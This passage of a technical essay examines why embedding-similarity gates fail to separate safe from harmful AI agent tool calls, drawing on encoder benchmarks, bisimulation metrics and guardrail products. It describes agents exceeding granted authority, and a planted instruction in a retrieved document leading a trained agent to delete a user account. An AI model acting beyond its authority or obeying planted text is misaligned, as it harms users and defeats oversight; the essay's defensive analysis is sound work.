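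Newer encoders have not solved negation either. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to six search collections and measured how much of the relevant information still appeared among the top results. On five of the six, scores for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a recent encoder from Jina fell on both of the paper's measures. Their scores usually fell more than those of BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

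### Numbers, names and code

Tool calls contain few ordinary sentences. Their effects depend on amounts, identifiers, paths and short commands, some of which encoders represent especially poorly.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 encoders could match questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with the correct one of two answers that differed only in the number. The encoders were correct 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit integers, which they often split into several tokens. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs.

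Numbers were even harder to tell apart inside a sentence. Deng and colleagues wrote a thousand sentences about a shareholding, changing only its size, from 1 to 1,000. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1, much higher than those of the bare numbers. A similarity near 1 may well be right for calls to remove 3 and 4 servers, but the poor results on the matching task suggest that encoders also blur larger differences.

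One problem is that encoders respond to how a number looks. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) found that two popular encoders place "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Across 24 encoders, the embeddings ranked 68% of such comparisons correctly, and the best model reached 75%. Larger models were not clearly better, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder did slightly worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Learning a separate weight for each dimension, much as in Cao's repair, improved the ranking only a little.

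Plain character matching often handles names at least as well as an embedding does. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that, in code search, encoders clearly beat a fair version of BM25 only when the query contained no rare identifier, and that combining the methods worked better than either alone. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that an encoder can connect "OKC" with Oklahoma City but may miss that "Montegomery" is a misspelling of Montgomery. On short names, the encoder missed the right match more often without character matching. There seem to be no comparable tests on file paths, but a path is largely a string of such names.

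The size of a change in a program's embedding is a poor guide to the change in the program's behaviour. *CreativeBench* (2026) measured how far harmless edits moved the embedding of a program. Renaming one variable lowered the cosine similarity by 0.0008, while adding a short comment lowered it by 0.0075, about nine times as much. Both are small compared with the average difference of 0.08 between different models' solutions to the same task. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does, so the embedding should barely change, but the name in call A determines which database loses its table.

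In security patches, by contrast, a small edit matters a great deal. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, compared 3,789 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. Mean similarity ranged from 0.977 to 0.999 across five code models. Farhad and Dass read high similarity as a sign that some risk may remain after the patch, but it could equally mean that a correct repair barely changes the embedding. They give no figure for unrelated functions, which readers would need to judge how high these values are.

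*Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested UniXcoder, one of the five models, on harmless edits. Sun and colleagues rewrote short programs without changing their behavior, and checked each new version with 100 tests. Light renaming and reformatting lowered UniXcoder's similarity to 0.934 on average, and adding large amounts of code that had no effect lowered it to 0.547. Both kinds of edit moved the embedding further than the security repairs did, which left an average similarity of 0.977. The comparison is rough because Sun and colleagues used short exercises, while Farhad and Dass used functions from real software, where a small edit is a smaller share of the text.

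Sun and colleagues also tested whether 14 encoders could recognise programs that do the same job. This matters for calls B and D, which destroy the same orders in different words. Given a solution to a programming problem, the encoder had to find a solution to the same problem in another language. In a second task, it had to find other programs by the same author:

| Encoder | Same problem in the top ten | Same author in the top ten |
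|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 99.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 32.3% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 17.6% | 95.2% |

The best encoders did impressively on the first task and may well place B and D close together. But across all 14 encoders, those that did better at one task tended to do worse at the other, with a correlation of −0.93. Those that were good at recognising a shared purpose also tended to react less to renaming and other details of wording. This suggests that an encoder chosen because it recognises D as a version of B may be a poor choice for telling A from B, though the evidence is limited because every edit in the study preserved behaviour.

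Detectors that look for programs with the same function can still be sensitive to variable names. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) reports that one such detector rejected a correct match after changes to variable names, such as `numCases` to `lie`.

### The cost of making one vector more sensitive

Theoretical results give reason to expect errors from any method that compares two texts by reducing each to a single vector. Kang and colleagues (2025) proved that in models that place images and captions in the same space, no arrangement of vectors can group related concepts and also correctly represent which property belongs to which object, where objects are, and what a "not" applies to. Ralev and colleagues extended the argument to text.

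Suppose a text mentions two things, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its embedding $e$ has to stay close to both so that searches for either will find it. The best position is then roughly their sum, scaled back to length 1:

$$e(x_1 x_2) \approx \frac{e(x_1) + e(x_2)}{\lVert e(x_1) + e(x_2) \rVert}$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so "drop the test table and keep the production table" gets an embedding close to that of "drop the production table and keep the test table". An encoder can move the two apart, but only within the same space it uses to group texts by topic. Ralev and colleagues state the result for text only informally. How strongly it applies depends on how closely real encoders have to follow the sum, which only experiments could show.

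They trained four encoders twice. One version saw only the ordinary question-and-answer data. The other also saw about 24,000 near misses, pairs of sentences with almost the same words but a different meaning because of a negation, a change of order or a spatial term. Training pushed each such pair apart. They then tested both versions on NanoBEIR, a collection of general search tasks, using a score for how high the relevant documents rank among the first ten results:

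| Encoder | Ordinary training | With near misses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

In return, the encoders rated negated sentences and sentences with changed spatial terms as clearly less similar to the originals. The gain was less clear for changes in order or in which word modifies which. All four encoders got worse at search, which supports the predicted conflict, but the size of the loss is less certain. A typical training run lasted about four minutes, and because that time was fixed, the near misses also left less time for ordinary examples. Longer or more careful training might reduce the loss, particularly for the largest encoder.

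Comparing tokens directly avoids compressing each text into one vector. Ralev and colleagues first used the pooled embeddings to find 100 candidates, then compared every token in the query with every token in each candidate, producing a grid of cosines. MaxSim, a popular way to score the grid, takes the best match for each token and averages these. In the invented 20-token example, 19 tokens have exact matches and `test` matches `prod` at 0.6, so the score is again 0.98. MaxSim improved general search but gave near misses almost the same scores as true matches. A small neural network trained to recognise patterns in the grid was much better at separating near misses from true matches.

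### Known words and unseen names

A company could train an encoder to separate A from B. It would collect many calls on databases with words such as `test`, `staging`, `prod` and `live` in their names, and label pairs that differ only in that word as unrelated. The results on negation suggest that this would work for a distinction that appears often enough in the training examples. Worse performance on general search would hardly matter if the company used the encoder only to check calls.

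The encoder has difficulty with names that give no hint of their role. Suppose the shop adds two databases called `vega` and `orion`, one for testing and one for customers. The encoder has learned what `test` and `prod` usually imply, but nothing about these two names. It might have learned that any change of database name matters, and so place calls on `vega` far from calls on `orion`. But it would then also separate `shop_test` from `shop_test_2`, and a similarity gate would block harmless calls on every new test database. The distance between two names also doesn't show which database holds the customers' data.

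If one company uses `vega` for testing and another for production, the same call has the same text at both, and so the same embedding. Wherever the encoder places it, that position will be misleading for one of them, and more training on other companies' calls can't fix this. The encoder can learn even less from an identifier like the PocketOS volume's.

The shop could retrain the encoder on its own list of databases, but it would have to repeat this whenever the list changed. Even an unchanged list can go out of date. If GitLab's standby server, db2, had taken over from db1, an encoder trained on the old roles would still place a command to empty db2 among the safe commands.

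## When a similarity threshold fails to separate safe calls from harmful ones

A better encoder would avoid many of these errors, but not all. A similarity threshold can fail because a harmful call scores higher than a harmless one, because the same text can lead to different outcomes, or because calls with similar text differ sharply in harm. The calculations below use invented similarity scores and the harms from the orders example.

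### A harmful call that scores higher than a harmless one

Suppose the shop's gate stores call A, which a reviewer has approved, and allows every call whose similarity to A is at least $t$. An agent then proposes two more calls, A′ and B. A′ is a short Python script that does exactly what A does, removing the same table from `shop_test`, but it looks different and scores 0.90. B scores 0.95, as in the averaging calculation for 20 tokens with unrelated database names.

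| Threshold $t$ | A′ (harmless) | B (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or lower | Allowed | Allowed |
| Above 0.90, up to 0.95 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Above 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked |

No threshold allows A′ and blocks B, because a threshold only decides where to cut the ranking, and the ranking puts the two in the wrong order. The threshold in the middle row is the worst choice because it makes both errors, blocking A′ and allowing B.

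A list of forbidden calls has the opposite problem. Suppose the gate stores B and blocks any call whose similarity to B is at least $t$. If A scores 0.95 and D, which empties the production table in different words, scores 0.90, then any threshold low enough to block D also blocks A.

This argument assumes only that the encoder ranks the calls in this order. That has to be measured for each encoder, but most encoders made this mistake in Cao's headline test. One such pair rules out a perfect threshold, though a gate that rarely receives such pairs may still make few errors.

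Storing examples of both kinds gets around the problem for A and B. Suppose the gate allows a call when it is closer to A than to B. For embeddings of length 1, this means

$$x \cdot u_A > x \cdot u_B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad x \cdot (u_A - u_B) > 0$$

where $x$ is the embedding of the new call. Whatever $u_A$ and $u_B$ have in common cancels out in the subtraction, so the score depends only on how they differ. This rule separates A from B, and it will probably also be right about other calls that name these two databases. For a call on `vega` or `orion`, though, the score could be close to zero, and some irrelevant detail of the wording could decide the result. More stored pairs would help, but only as long as the deciding fact is somewhere in the text.

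### The same text with two outcomes

In call C the deciding fact is the value of `$SHOP_DB`, which is not in the text. Suppose the variable points to production 2% of the time. Let $p$ be that share, $H = 10{,}000$ the harm of losing the production table, and $c = 1$ the cost of a false block. The average costs per call are

$$\text{always allow: } pH = 0.02 \times 10{,}000 = 200$$

$$\text{always block: } (1-p)\,c = 0.98 \times 1 = 0.98$$

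(The one unit of harm to the test table is left out, because the developer wanted that table gone.)

A rule that uses only the text gets the same input every time, so it can only allow C, block C or choose at random. If it allows C with probability $q$, the expected loss is $200q + 0.98(1-q)$, which is never below 0.98. Neither a better encoder nor a large language model given only the call can lower this minimum.

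The same formulas show when the text of a call is enough to decide whether to allow it. Allowing and blocking have the same expected loss when $p = c/(H+c)$, which is 1 in 10,001. If C reached production only once in 100,000 calls, always allowing it would have an expected loss of about 0.1 per call, and few companies would bother to check.

A check that reads the variable can bring the loss per call below 0.98 by blocking C only when the variable points to production, but it must rarely mistake production for test. If it makes that mistake in a share $e$ of production cases, the loss is $200e$ per call, which is below 0.98 only if $e$ is below 0.49%, or about 1 in 204. If it missed 1% of production cases, the loss would be 2 per call, about twice the loss from blocking everything.

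This depends heavily on the small loss assigned to a false block. In the TACT-Bench tests, agents nearly always failed their task after a guard permanently blocked an authorised call. If such a failure counts as a loss of 50 units, always blocking loses 49 units per call on average, and a check that reads the variable is worth having even if it misses almost a quarter of the production cases.

The same physical action can also have different consequences in different states. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, describes the next state as a function of the current state and the action, the same form as $T(s, a)$. Pushing an object to the edge of a table may be fine during cleaning but is dangerous if someone is standing nearby or the object could fall. The result also depends on where the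 robot touches the object, what kind of contact they already have, and how heavy, slippery or stiff the object is. A slight change in position can move the point of contact, so the same force sends the object along a different path.

Ma and colleagues contrast this with digital systems, "where identical inputs produce identical outputs". As C shows, that is true only if the state counts as part of the input. They also conclude that checking an action before execution is fundamentally insufficient. This conclusion is too strong for databases, where a check can read a variable and get an exact answer. It is more plausible for robots, which often have to estimate friction or the position of a partly hidden object, and may well be wrong more than 1 time in 204.

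### Small differences in text and large differences in harm

A shop might accept a gate that makes some mistakes if calls close to an approved one could never be much more harmful. This would require a limit on how fast harm changes as the text changes:

$$|H(s,a) - H(s,b)| \le L \, d(a,b)$$

Here $H(s,a)$ is the harm of call $a$ in state $s$, $d(a,b)$ is one minus the cosine similarity of calls $a$ and $b$, and $L$ is a constant. This is a Lipschitz condition. If $L$ is small, similar calls have similar harms.

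A and B are at a distance of 0.05, and their harms are 1 and 10,000, so $L$ must be at least $9{,}999 / 0.05 = 199{,}980$, or about 200,000. With this $L$, a call at a distance of 0.01 from an approved one may still differ from it by 2,000 units of harm, which corresponds to 600 lost orders. To guarantee a difference of at most one unit, the gate would have to require a distance of at most 0.000005, or a similarity of at least 0.999995. In the CreativeBench measurements, renaming a single variable in a program lowered the similarity by 160 times that distance, so a gate with this guarantee would accept little except exact copies.

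Changing the unit of harm doesn't help, because it shrinks $L$ and the acceptable difference by the same factor. Measuring harm on a logarithmic scale gives a much lower limit on harm, but only if no other pair of calls is worse than A and B. A would then be at 0 and B at 4, so $L$ could be as low as 80, and a call at a distance of 0.01 from A could do at most about 6 units of harm. But one pair gives only a minimum for $L$. To find its true value, the shop would need to know the harm of every call it might receive, which the gate was supposed to make unnecessary.

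The condition must also hold in the worst case. Most small edits to a call change nothing, but harm jumps when an edit changes a database name, a path or a setting. A similarity gate can therefore do well on ordinary traffic, but the jumps are the reason for having a guard. For call C in two different states, the distance is 0 while the harm differs by 9,999 units, so no value of $L$ is large enough.

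### Measuring distance by consequences

Distance in text doesn't follow distance in harm. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, have developed measures of distance that depend on consequences. They describe the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probability of each next state.

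Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states. This is a very strict test. If a call fails 1.0% of the time in one state and 1.1% in the other, and the failure matters, the states are not bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance:

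$$d(s,u) = \max_a \big( c_R\,|R(s,a) - R(u,a)| + c_T\,K_d(P_{s,a}, P_{u,a}) \big)$$

The first term compares the rewards of an action $a$ in states $s$ and $u$. The second compares what happens next. $P_{s,a}$ gives the probability of each next state, and $K_d$, the Kantorovich distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If each action has only one possible result, $K_d$ is the distance between the two resulting states. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to at most 1.

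Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by setting every distance to 0 and then applying the formula repeatedly. After $n$ rounds the error is at most $c_T^n$, so with $c_T = 0.9$, 44 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.01.

This distance has the property that text similarity lacks. Ferns and colleagues proved that

$$c_R\,|V^*(s) - V^*(u)| \le d(s,u)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, and the bound holds if $c_T$ is at least $\gamma$. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a version without the weight $c_R$, in which the distance limits the difference in value directly.

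The formula compares states under the same action, while a guard has to compare different calls. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, extended it to pairs of a state and an action:

$$\delta\big((s,a),(u,b)\big) = c_R\,|R(s,a) - R(u,b)| + c_T\,K_d(P_{s,a}, P_{u,b})$$

They then defined two states as close if every action in one has a close counterpart in the other, even if the two actions have different names. Their example is a cross-shaped grid with a reward at the centre, where going south in the northern arm is equivalent to going north in the southern arm. A distance defined this way can match B and D, which do the same thing. The new distance between states is never larger than the old one, and it still limits the difference in value. In the grid example, they used it to reduce 25 cells to about 6 or 7 groups.

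For the orders example, let the reward be $1 - \text{harm}/10{,}000$, so that A earns 0.9999, and B and D earn 0. Let $\gamma$ and $c_T$ be 0.9 and $c_R$ be 0.1. In the first round all distances between states are still 0, so

$$\delta(A,B) = 0.1 \times |0.9999 - 0| + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.09999$$

If the harm figures already include all later losses, further rounds add nothing. Dividing by $c_R$ and converting back into units of harm gives 9,999, which is exactly the difference between A and B. The same calculation for the other calls gives:

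| Pair | Distance in text | Distance in consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.09999 |
| B and D | 0.10 | 0 |
| C pointing to test and C pointing to production | 0 | 0.09999 |

The later rounds matter when harm is delayed. Suppose neither A nor B causes a loss at first, but trying to ship the next day's orders earns 1 after A and 0 after B. The first round gives A and B a distance of 0. It also gives the two resulting states a distance of $0.1 \times |1 - 0| = 0.1$, so the second round gives A and B a distance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

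The guarantee covers only the consequences that the rewards measure. If the rewards leave out privacy, a call that leaks customer addresses can have a distance of 0 from one that doesn't. The bound also assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, which is doubtful if it has just deleted a table. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss that appears after 20 steps counts for only 12% of its size. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the value bounds to settings without a discount, where a late loss counts in full.

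A larger problem is that calculating the distance requires the rewards and transition probabilities, and Ferns and colleagues assume a "fixed, known" process. Developers compare texts because they don't have such a model. If the shop had one, a guard could look up what B does in the current state and block it, without comparing it with anything. Calculating the consequence distance requires much more of the model than that lookup does, because the distance also depends on chains of later states.

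The distance also takes a lot of computation. The number of operations for the method of Ferns and colleagues grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states. Forty yes-or-no facts about the shop's systems would give about a trillion states, and the fourth power of that is about $10^{48}$. Ferns and colleagues tested their method on a grid of only 25 cells and still said that computing the distances between all pairs of states was not practical. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes methods that need less computation, including an approximation that a program learns, for environments in which each action has only one possible result. The distance is therefore more useful for defining what a similarity score should measure than for checking calls.

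### Older doubts about similarity

Philosophers and computer scientists had found much the same problem long before AI agents. In the early 1970s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the habit of explaining things by saying that they are alike in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". Its French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), includes an example much like the orders example. Two glasses contain a colourless liquid and a third contains a bright red one. The first two look more alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group the first with the third.

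Goodman's "Seven Strictures on Similarity" argues that whether two actions are instances of the same behavior depends on what one is interested in. Someone told to "do that again" may sensibly ask whether this means swatting another fly or repeating the same movement. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a call that deletes a test table called `orders` may have meant to allow deleting any test table, deleting any table called `orders`, or deleting this one table once. A similarity score doesn't show which of these the reviewer meant.

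Goodman also shows that counting shared properties doesn't help. If every possible group of things counts as a property, then in a world of $n$ things any two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, so every pair is equally similar. Someone has to decide which properties matter, and that depends on the purpose. At an airport, the pilot cares about a suitcase's weight and its owner cares about where it is going. Once someone has chosen the property, the word "similar" is unnecessary. Saying that two calls are similar in that both use a test database just means that both use a test database, which a guard could check directly.

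Later theories of similarity avoid some of this criticism. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that similarity rises with the features two things share and falls with those that only one of them has, each weighted by its importance in the context. A gate could put a very large weight on whether a database holds customer data. This makes similarity precise, but somebody has to choose the weights and find out the facts, and once they have, the similarity score adds little to telling safe calls from harmful ones.

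A similarity gate relies on the assumption that the more similar a call is to an approved one, the less likely it is to do harm. A comparable assumption is common in *case-based reasoning*, a method in which a program solves a new problem by finding a past case and adapting its solution. *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*, a review of the field, describes the assumption that the more similar a past case is, the less work it takes to adapt.

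Smyth and Keane, in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, a technical report from 1994, tested this assumption with a program called Déjà Vu. It wrote control software for vehicles that carry steel around a mill. They compared ordinary similarity with a method that first worked out which changes each past case would need, using the program's own rules for adapting cases. The table gives the share of 45 new problems for which each method found the case that was easiest to adapt:

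| Stored cases | Ordinary similarity | Adaptation-guided method |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cases from one mill layout | 70% | 100% |
| 120 cases from eight layouts | 12% | 100% |

Similarity did so badly on the larger collection because it tended to select cases from the same mill, which mentioned exactly the same tracks and vehicles as the new problem. Cases from other mills were often easier to adapt. An encoder that matches calls by shared table names could fail in the same way. The adaptation-guided method was also faster, taking 120 seconds for 45 problems compared with 280.

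The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the method used the same adaptation rules that determined how easy a case was to adapt. Smyth and Keane accept that better weights would improve ordinary similarity, but argue that such weights would implicitly contain the knowledge their method uses explicitly. They returned to the subject in *Adaptation-Guided Retrieval* (Smyth and Keane, 1998), an article in *Artificial Intelligence* whose subtitle questions "the similarity assumption in reasoning". Retrieval errors mattered less in Déjà Vu than they would in a guard, because a badly chosen case mostly just slowed the system down.

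### Harm and granted authority

The text of a call also leaves out what the user has authorised, which Shawn Li and Yue Zhao formalise in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. Let $\text{auth}(a)$ be the authority that an action $a$ uses, such as permission to delete anything in `shop_prod`, and let $G$ be everything the user has permitted. The action exceeds what the user authorised if $\text{auth}(a)$ is not contained in $G$. Suppose the shop has moved its orders to a new system and the owner asks an agent to delete the old table, so call B is what the owner wants. If the agent instead issues B on its own initiative because it thinks the table is unused, the text and the state can be exactly the same, but the agent has exceeded its authority.

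Li and Zhao propose that a good action must do what the user intended, stay within $G$, and not follow instructions an attacker has planted, a combination they call action alignment. The usual agent safety tests record only whether an agent refused harmful requests and complied with harmless ones. An agent that completes a harmless task with access to a whole account scores the same as one that uses access to a single folder, so these tests can't detect excess authority.

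This works as an argument against any guard that sees only the call. But Li and Zhao also say that intent and authority are absent from everything the model reads, and that no training can therefore make it act safely. An agent's input often contains such facts. The user may have written "only touch the test database", the system's instructions may list what the agent is allowed to do, and an earlier query may have returned the name of the current database. The models in the SameFact tests used such facts when given them, though imperfectly.

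The paper's main example also counts against the stronger claim. An agent retrieves a document containing a request to demonstrate account deletion, supposedly for testing, by removing user 7731. The original model refuses. A version trained to resist planted instructions deletes the account because the request contains none of the words it learned to associate with danger, and it obeys 78% of such attacks. Both versions read the same text, so if that text contained nothing relevant, the original model would have had no basis for doing better. However, the original model may be wary of all deletions, and testing whether it carries out authorised ones would help settle this.

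Li and Zhao also cite an earlier study in which models without any such training used only the authority they needed in under 15% of requests. They attribute this to the absence of $G$ from the input. But they report that narrow tools require details such as a folder, while broad tools require few or none, and that models tend to take the easier option. A model that picks the broad tool to avoid naming a folder may well have had enough information to identify the folder and not used it.

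How far an agent can infer its authority is therefore still unsettled, and Li and Zhao list it among the open problems. Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the answer. They want a separate program to hold the list of permissions and check each call against it before the call runs. An attacker can write misleading text into the agent's input but can't so easily change a list that the agent has no access to. But the program also has to work out $\text{auth}(a)$, which requires information about the state as well as the list. For C, the program has to read the variable, and for the PocketOS call it has to find out what is stored on the volume.

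### Adding the state or the effects to an embedding

A developer who wants to keep the similarity gate could add a description of the state to the text before embedding it. C would then include a note such as "role: production, backup: 6 hours old", so its text would differ between the two outcomes. This solves the problem of missing state, provided the note is correct, current and complete.

The scores can still come out in the wrong order. Take the 20-token calls A and B, whose similarity is 0.95 if their database names are unrelated, and add 40 tokens of description in which only the role differs. Two tokens out of 60 now differ, so the simple averaging calculation gives

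$$1 - \frac{2}{60} \approx 0.967$$

Adding the state has made the two calls more similar. The same deletion in `shop_test_2`, another test database with a different region, size and backup time, differs from A in four tokens, and its similarity to A falls to 0.933. The harmless call again scores lower than the harmful one. A trained encoder might give more weight to the role, but it would also have to handle the numbers, which encoders represent poorly. Restoring from a backup that is six hours old instead of half an hour old would lose the shop 2,750 more orders.

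Someone also has to read the state to write the note. Once a program has read that the database's role is "production", it can apply a rule to that fact, and an embedding adds little. An embedding might still help with facts that are hard to put into a rule, such as a colleague's free-text warning that a migration is in progress.

The other proposal is to train the encoder on what calls do instead of on which texts belong together. This would improve a guard that still reads only the call. The encoder could learn to place D near B and to represent C as dangerous on average, with an expected harm of $0.02 \times 10{,}000 + 0.98 \times 1 = 200.98$ units. The guard would then block C every time, which is the best decision the text allows but still carries an expected loss of 0.98 per call.

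To do better, the encoder must also take the state as input. Research on control problems already does this. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020), programs learn separate embeddings for states and actions, and an action's embedding depends on the state in which the agent takes it. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) applies related ideas to actions that vary continuously, such as the force of a motor. An embedding doesn't have to preserve everything. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes methods that keep only the parts of the environment's behavior that matter for a particular objective. For the shop, the part that matters might be the loss of customer data.

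At this point the encoder has become a kind of consequence model, so it needs many examples of a state, a call and the state that followed. An agent in a simulated grid can collect these by trying every action, but the shop can't delete its production table to find out what happens. Companies also lose databases too rarely, and in too many different ways, for their own records to contain enough examples.

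The shop could instead rehearse the deletions on a copy of its systems, if the copy behaves enough like the original. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a distance between states in two different environments and proves that it limits the difference between their values. Calculating this distance requires a model of both the copy and production. Without one, the shop can't be sure that the copy has the same backups, permissions and connections to other systems, which decided the outcome of several of the real incidents.

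## Checks that compare a call's text with rules and past cases

A developer who compares texts doesn't need a model of the shop's systems or a copy to rehearse on. An encoder, some stored texts and a threshold are enough, and this is a large part of the appeal. Developers and researchers have used such comparisons in at least five ways:

| Design | What the software compares | What a high score means | Main risk |
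|---|---|---|---|
| Policy retrieval | The call and passages of policy | The passage is relevant | The right rule doesn't turn up, which can lead to a false allow |
| Nearest past case | The call and calls with known verdicts | The old verdict applies again | A false allow near an approved call, a false block near a forbidden one |
| Canonical form | The user's message and example messages | The message has the same intent | The wrong intent permits an action |
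| Cache | A new request and earlier ones | The old answer or plan will do | A stale or unsuitable answer or plan |
| MELON | The agent's call and calls from a run without the user's task | The call comes from planted instructions | A missed attack or a false block |

### Rules, verdicts and intents

To find the relevant policy, a program splits the company's rules into passages and embeds each one. When the agent proposes a call, the program embeds the call, retrieves the nearest passages and gives them to a language model or a person, who decides whether to allow it. A threshold, or a limit such as the nearest five, determines only which rules the judge sees, but a judge who doesn't see the right rule may allow the call. For example, a rule about "dropping tables" might rank too low to be retrieved for call D, which empties the table with `DELETE`.

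NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding checks to applications built on language models, has the necessary similarity search. The library uses it to search a knowledge base and to detect a user's intent, according to NVIDIA's *Custom Embedding Providers for NeMo Guardrails*. A developer who kept policies in that knowledge base would still need a way to apply them to a call.

A program can do without a judge by copying the verdict of the nearest past case. It embeds the new call, finds the closest stored call and reuses its verdict if the similarity score passes a threshold. A product called AISIX does this with forbidden texts. *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, part of its documentation, explains that AISIX blocks any text close enough to a stored example. It has no default threshold because scores from different encoders aren't comparable. The documentation uses 0.47, which falls between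 the scores of two demonstration requests. *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* tells developers to score some texts they want to block and some they want to serve, then choose a threshold that balances the two groups. If the groups' scores overlap, developers have to choose which errors to accept.

NeMo Guardrails takes a third approach, turning a user's message into a *canonical form*, a short standard phrase for what the user wants, such as "ask to delete a table". The developer writes example messages for each form. The software finds the five examples nearest to the message and puts them in a prompt for a language model, which writes the canonical form, according to *Guardrails*, a set of notes on the library's architecture. *NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA's introduction to the project, describes how rules called dialog rails use the form to determine whether an action should run.

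Here similarity only selects examples, and the language model decides. But the library also has a mode that uses embeddings alone, which is off by default and requires the developer to supply a threshold, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration File Reference*. NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config* explains that below the threshold, the library uses either a fixed intent or the language model. The library therefore skips the language model when a message scores high, which is risky if "show the old orders" and "delete the old orders" score high against each other. The canonical form also describes the request, not the call, so the agent may still propose call B when a user asks for something harmless on `shop_test`.

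These features are in commercial products. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* says the company includes the library in its OpenShift AI platform and developers can send tool data to it for checking. vLLM Semantic Router, which directs requests to different models, matches the requests with example phrases such as "password reset", and its documentation uses similarity thresholds of 0.72 and 0.75. Most of this documentation is about comparing what users write, so it is much weaker evidence that companies approve tool calls by similarity. It also doesn't show how many companies use the features.

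### Reusing answers and plans

A *semantic cache* saves money by reusing a language model's earlier answers. It embeds each new request and, if the request is close enough to an old one, returns the old answer. A gate that stores approved calls makes much the same decision, and researchers have measured the mistakes that caches make.

Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, compares two pairs of requests. "Check email" and "send email" have a similarity of 0.91 but need different tools. "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?" ask for the same share price but score only about 0.65. These pairs are illustrations, not averages, but no similarity threshold could match the second pair without also matching the first.

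Basu also tested an imitation of GPTCache, a popular semantic cache, on 20 kinds of requests. With a similarity threshold of 0.70, it reused an answer for 16.9% of requests, and 83.1% of those matches were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut reuse by two thirds, to 5.6% of requests, but improved correctness only to 84.8%.

Basu instead gives each request a structured key made up of an action and its general target. "Check email from Alice" becomes `retrieve_email` and `email`, with Alice stored separately. A small trained classifier chose the correct key for 91.1% of requests in an easy test with eight kinds of request, but for only 55.3% in the harder test with 20. In one run of the harder test, a confidence threshold high enough to eliminate all errors excluded all but 9 of the 280 requests.

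This kind of key also suits a cache better than a guard. Calls A and B would share a key such as `delete_table` and `database`, with the database's name stored separately. A cache can reuse a plan for both calls because the steps are the same, but reusing permission would be disastrous because approval for one database would also apply to the other.

Some designs cache the plan and let a model fill in the details. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to reduce each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation". If a stored keyword matches exactly, another small model adapts the stored plan to the new request. Otherwise, a large model writes a new plan, and the system saves a version without names and numbers. On average, this halved costs and kept about 97% of the accuracy of always using the large model.

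They chose exact matching because semantic caches had produced many false matches. They then tried embedding the keywords and accepting approximate matches, using questions about company finances:

| Keyword match | Requests that reused a plan | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

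Even exact matching seems to lower accuracy. When the cache had room for only one plan and was almost never used, 92% of answers were correct, though at more than twice the cost. A company might well accept more errors in exchange for lower costs on financial questions whose answers someone can check, but this would be much harder to accept if the extra errors were deletions.

Caches can also miss changes in time and state. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about industrial equipment. A question about a work order's status has the same text before and after someone closes the order, so, as with call C, a cache that compares only the text can't detect that its answer is out of date.

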